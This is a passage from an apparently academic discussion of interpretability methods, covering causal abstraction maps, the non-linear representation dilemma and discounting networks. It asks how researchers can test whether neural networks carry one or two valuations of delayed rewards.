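Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation of a network needs to be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. The choice between a single value signal and competing systems still partly matters on this view, because the two accounts predict different effects when a researcher removes one valuation. If two descriptions predicted the same result for every intervention, asking which one the network uses would have no practical meaning.

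Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a more general objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. They assume that each layer keeps all the information about the input and can still produce any answer, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order. A map this flexible can carry out the algorithm itself, much as a very flexible probe can calculate a quantity that the model never computes.

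Sutter and colleagues used a flexible map to reach 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the name-completion task in untrained language models with random weights. A flexible enough map could therefore make a network appear to have an impulsive and a patient valuation when it has neither.

### What restricted maps and new inputs save

One reply is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, a linear map became more accurate roughly as the model learned the task, while a flexible map was nearly perfect from the start of training. But linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model, so they may also have learned part of the task themselves.

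It is also unclear whether a linear map is always the right restriction. Geiger and colleagues know of no large pretrained language model shown to store a variable of this kind non-linearly, but small recurrent networks sometimes store information that way. Competition between methods also encourages researchers to use more flexible maps. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that non-linear maps raised scores for locating variables on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. The scores may have risen because these maps find variables that linear ones miss, or because the maps compute the variables instead of finding them in the network.

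Another reply is to test the map on unfamiliar inputs. Sutter and colleagues' flexible map failed when they used different names for training and testing. Geiger and colleagues accept that, with unrestricted maps, a network implements any suitable algorithm in a minimal sense. They argue that a good explanation must also predict what the network does in new situations, which a contrived map is unlikely to do. For delayed rewards, researchers could fit the map on dollars and days and test it on euros and weeks, or hold out a range of delays for testing.

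Together, these replies exclude the most contrived maps, but they do not fully protect the test for two valuations. Suppose a single-value network computes V, and V_I happens to be readable from its delay code at the same layer, although the network never uses V_I. A linear map can define the patient valuation as whatever is left over:

V_P = (V − 0.4V_I) / 0.6

Even if a network has only one value signal, V, a map can describe the layer by V_I and V_P as long as V_I is readable from it. Changing V_I while holding this V_P fixed changes V by 0.4 times the change in V_I, as the competing-systems algorithm predicts. The network would therefore pass the test, and it would also pass on new amounts and delays if V_I stayed readable. Allowing only rotations makes such a map harder to find but may not exclude it.

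Swapping the outputs of whole heads and MLPs avoids this loophole, because the researcher can't construct a convenient direction. However, this approach misses valuations that share components.

Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be. Researchers can instead decide by experiment, choosing the most flexible map that still rarely finds two valuations in networks built to have only one. They can also compare a language model's score with the scores of those networks instead of with zero. Both steps help only if the language model stores its variables in a similar way to the built networks.

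### Existing networks that discount

Some existing networks have useful parts of this design. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) built agents that learn by trial and error and have a known mechanism of the "many discount rates" kind. The agents combine many exponential discount rates into one hyperbolic value, using the averaging described earlier for dopamine neurons. The network has a shared representation of the situation and a separate output for each of a limited number of discount factors γ, where γ is the fraction of value that remains after each step. A weighted sum of these outputs approximates the hyperbolic value, and the agent takes the action with the highest sum.

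In a simple test, the agent chose between paths, where path i took i² steps and gave a reward of i. With k = 0.05, the combined values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 or more for single exponential rates. But an agent could choose the best path without having accurate values. An agent with one rate, γ = 0.975, did so even though it would value a reward of 10 after 100 steps at 0.80, when the hyperbolic value is 1.67.

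Fedus and colleagues also trained agents on Atari video games. One agent learned values at many discount rates but used the values from only one rate to choose its actions. It did about as well as the hyperbolic version, so the benefit seems to come from learning the extra values, not from acting on them. This agent can be used for calibration as an example of a network with valuations it doesn't use to choose actions. However, none of these agents is a transformer that reads offers as text, and none has just two valuations, one impulsive and one patient.

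In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a small transformer, with eight layers and about 10 million parameters, on a million equations such as 0.8 × 1 + 0.8² × 10 = 7.2. They then wrote human choice problems as equations, with a fixed discount factor of 0.85 per year, and used the network's final-layer activations to predict what people chose. The activations explained 67.8% and 95.5% of the variation in two sets of delayed-reward choices, compared with 53.4% and 36.1% for a hyperbolic function.

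A regression fitted to human data predicts these choices from the network's activations; the network does not make the choices. Much of the fit remained when the training equations had answers with random signs (60.7% and 80.1%), so the fit doesn't depend entirely on learning to calculate values correctly.

Another result shows that discount curves read from activations can be misleading. Zhu and colleagues gave a network exponential discount factors from 0.99⁰ to 0.99³⁰ and reduced its activations to one dimension. A hyperbola with k = 0.08 fitted them, but at 30 days the hyperbola is at 0.29, while 0.99³⁰ is 0.74. They had rescaled the activations to run from 0 to 1, so the curve describes how the network spaces these numbers, not how much it discounts. A researcher who saw only the curve might conclude that the network was a hyperbolic discounter.

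Zhu and colleagues controlled everything the network learned from, but they did not impose a mechanism on it or intervene on its activations, so how it calculates is still unknown. They leave interpretability work to future research.

For delayed-reward choice, researchers have networks that discount at many rates and a small transformer with fully known training data. They developed the training procedure and the scoring methods on other tasks. In the work described here, no one has trained matched single-value and two-valuation transformers, tested them blind, or measured how often probes, patching, steering or ablation lead to the wrong conclusion. We therefore don't know how often any of these methods would falsely detect two systems.

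Showing that error rates from small, single-task networks apply to a model with billions of parameters will be harder than finding the computing power, since Gupta and colleagues trained most of their networks within a working day. They suggest treating small networks as a minimum standard, because a method that fails on them is unlikely to succeed on a large language model. To test the methods at a larger scale, researchers could use the same strict training to build either one valuation or two into an existing language model, then check whether testers can tell which version they have.
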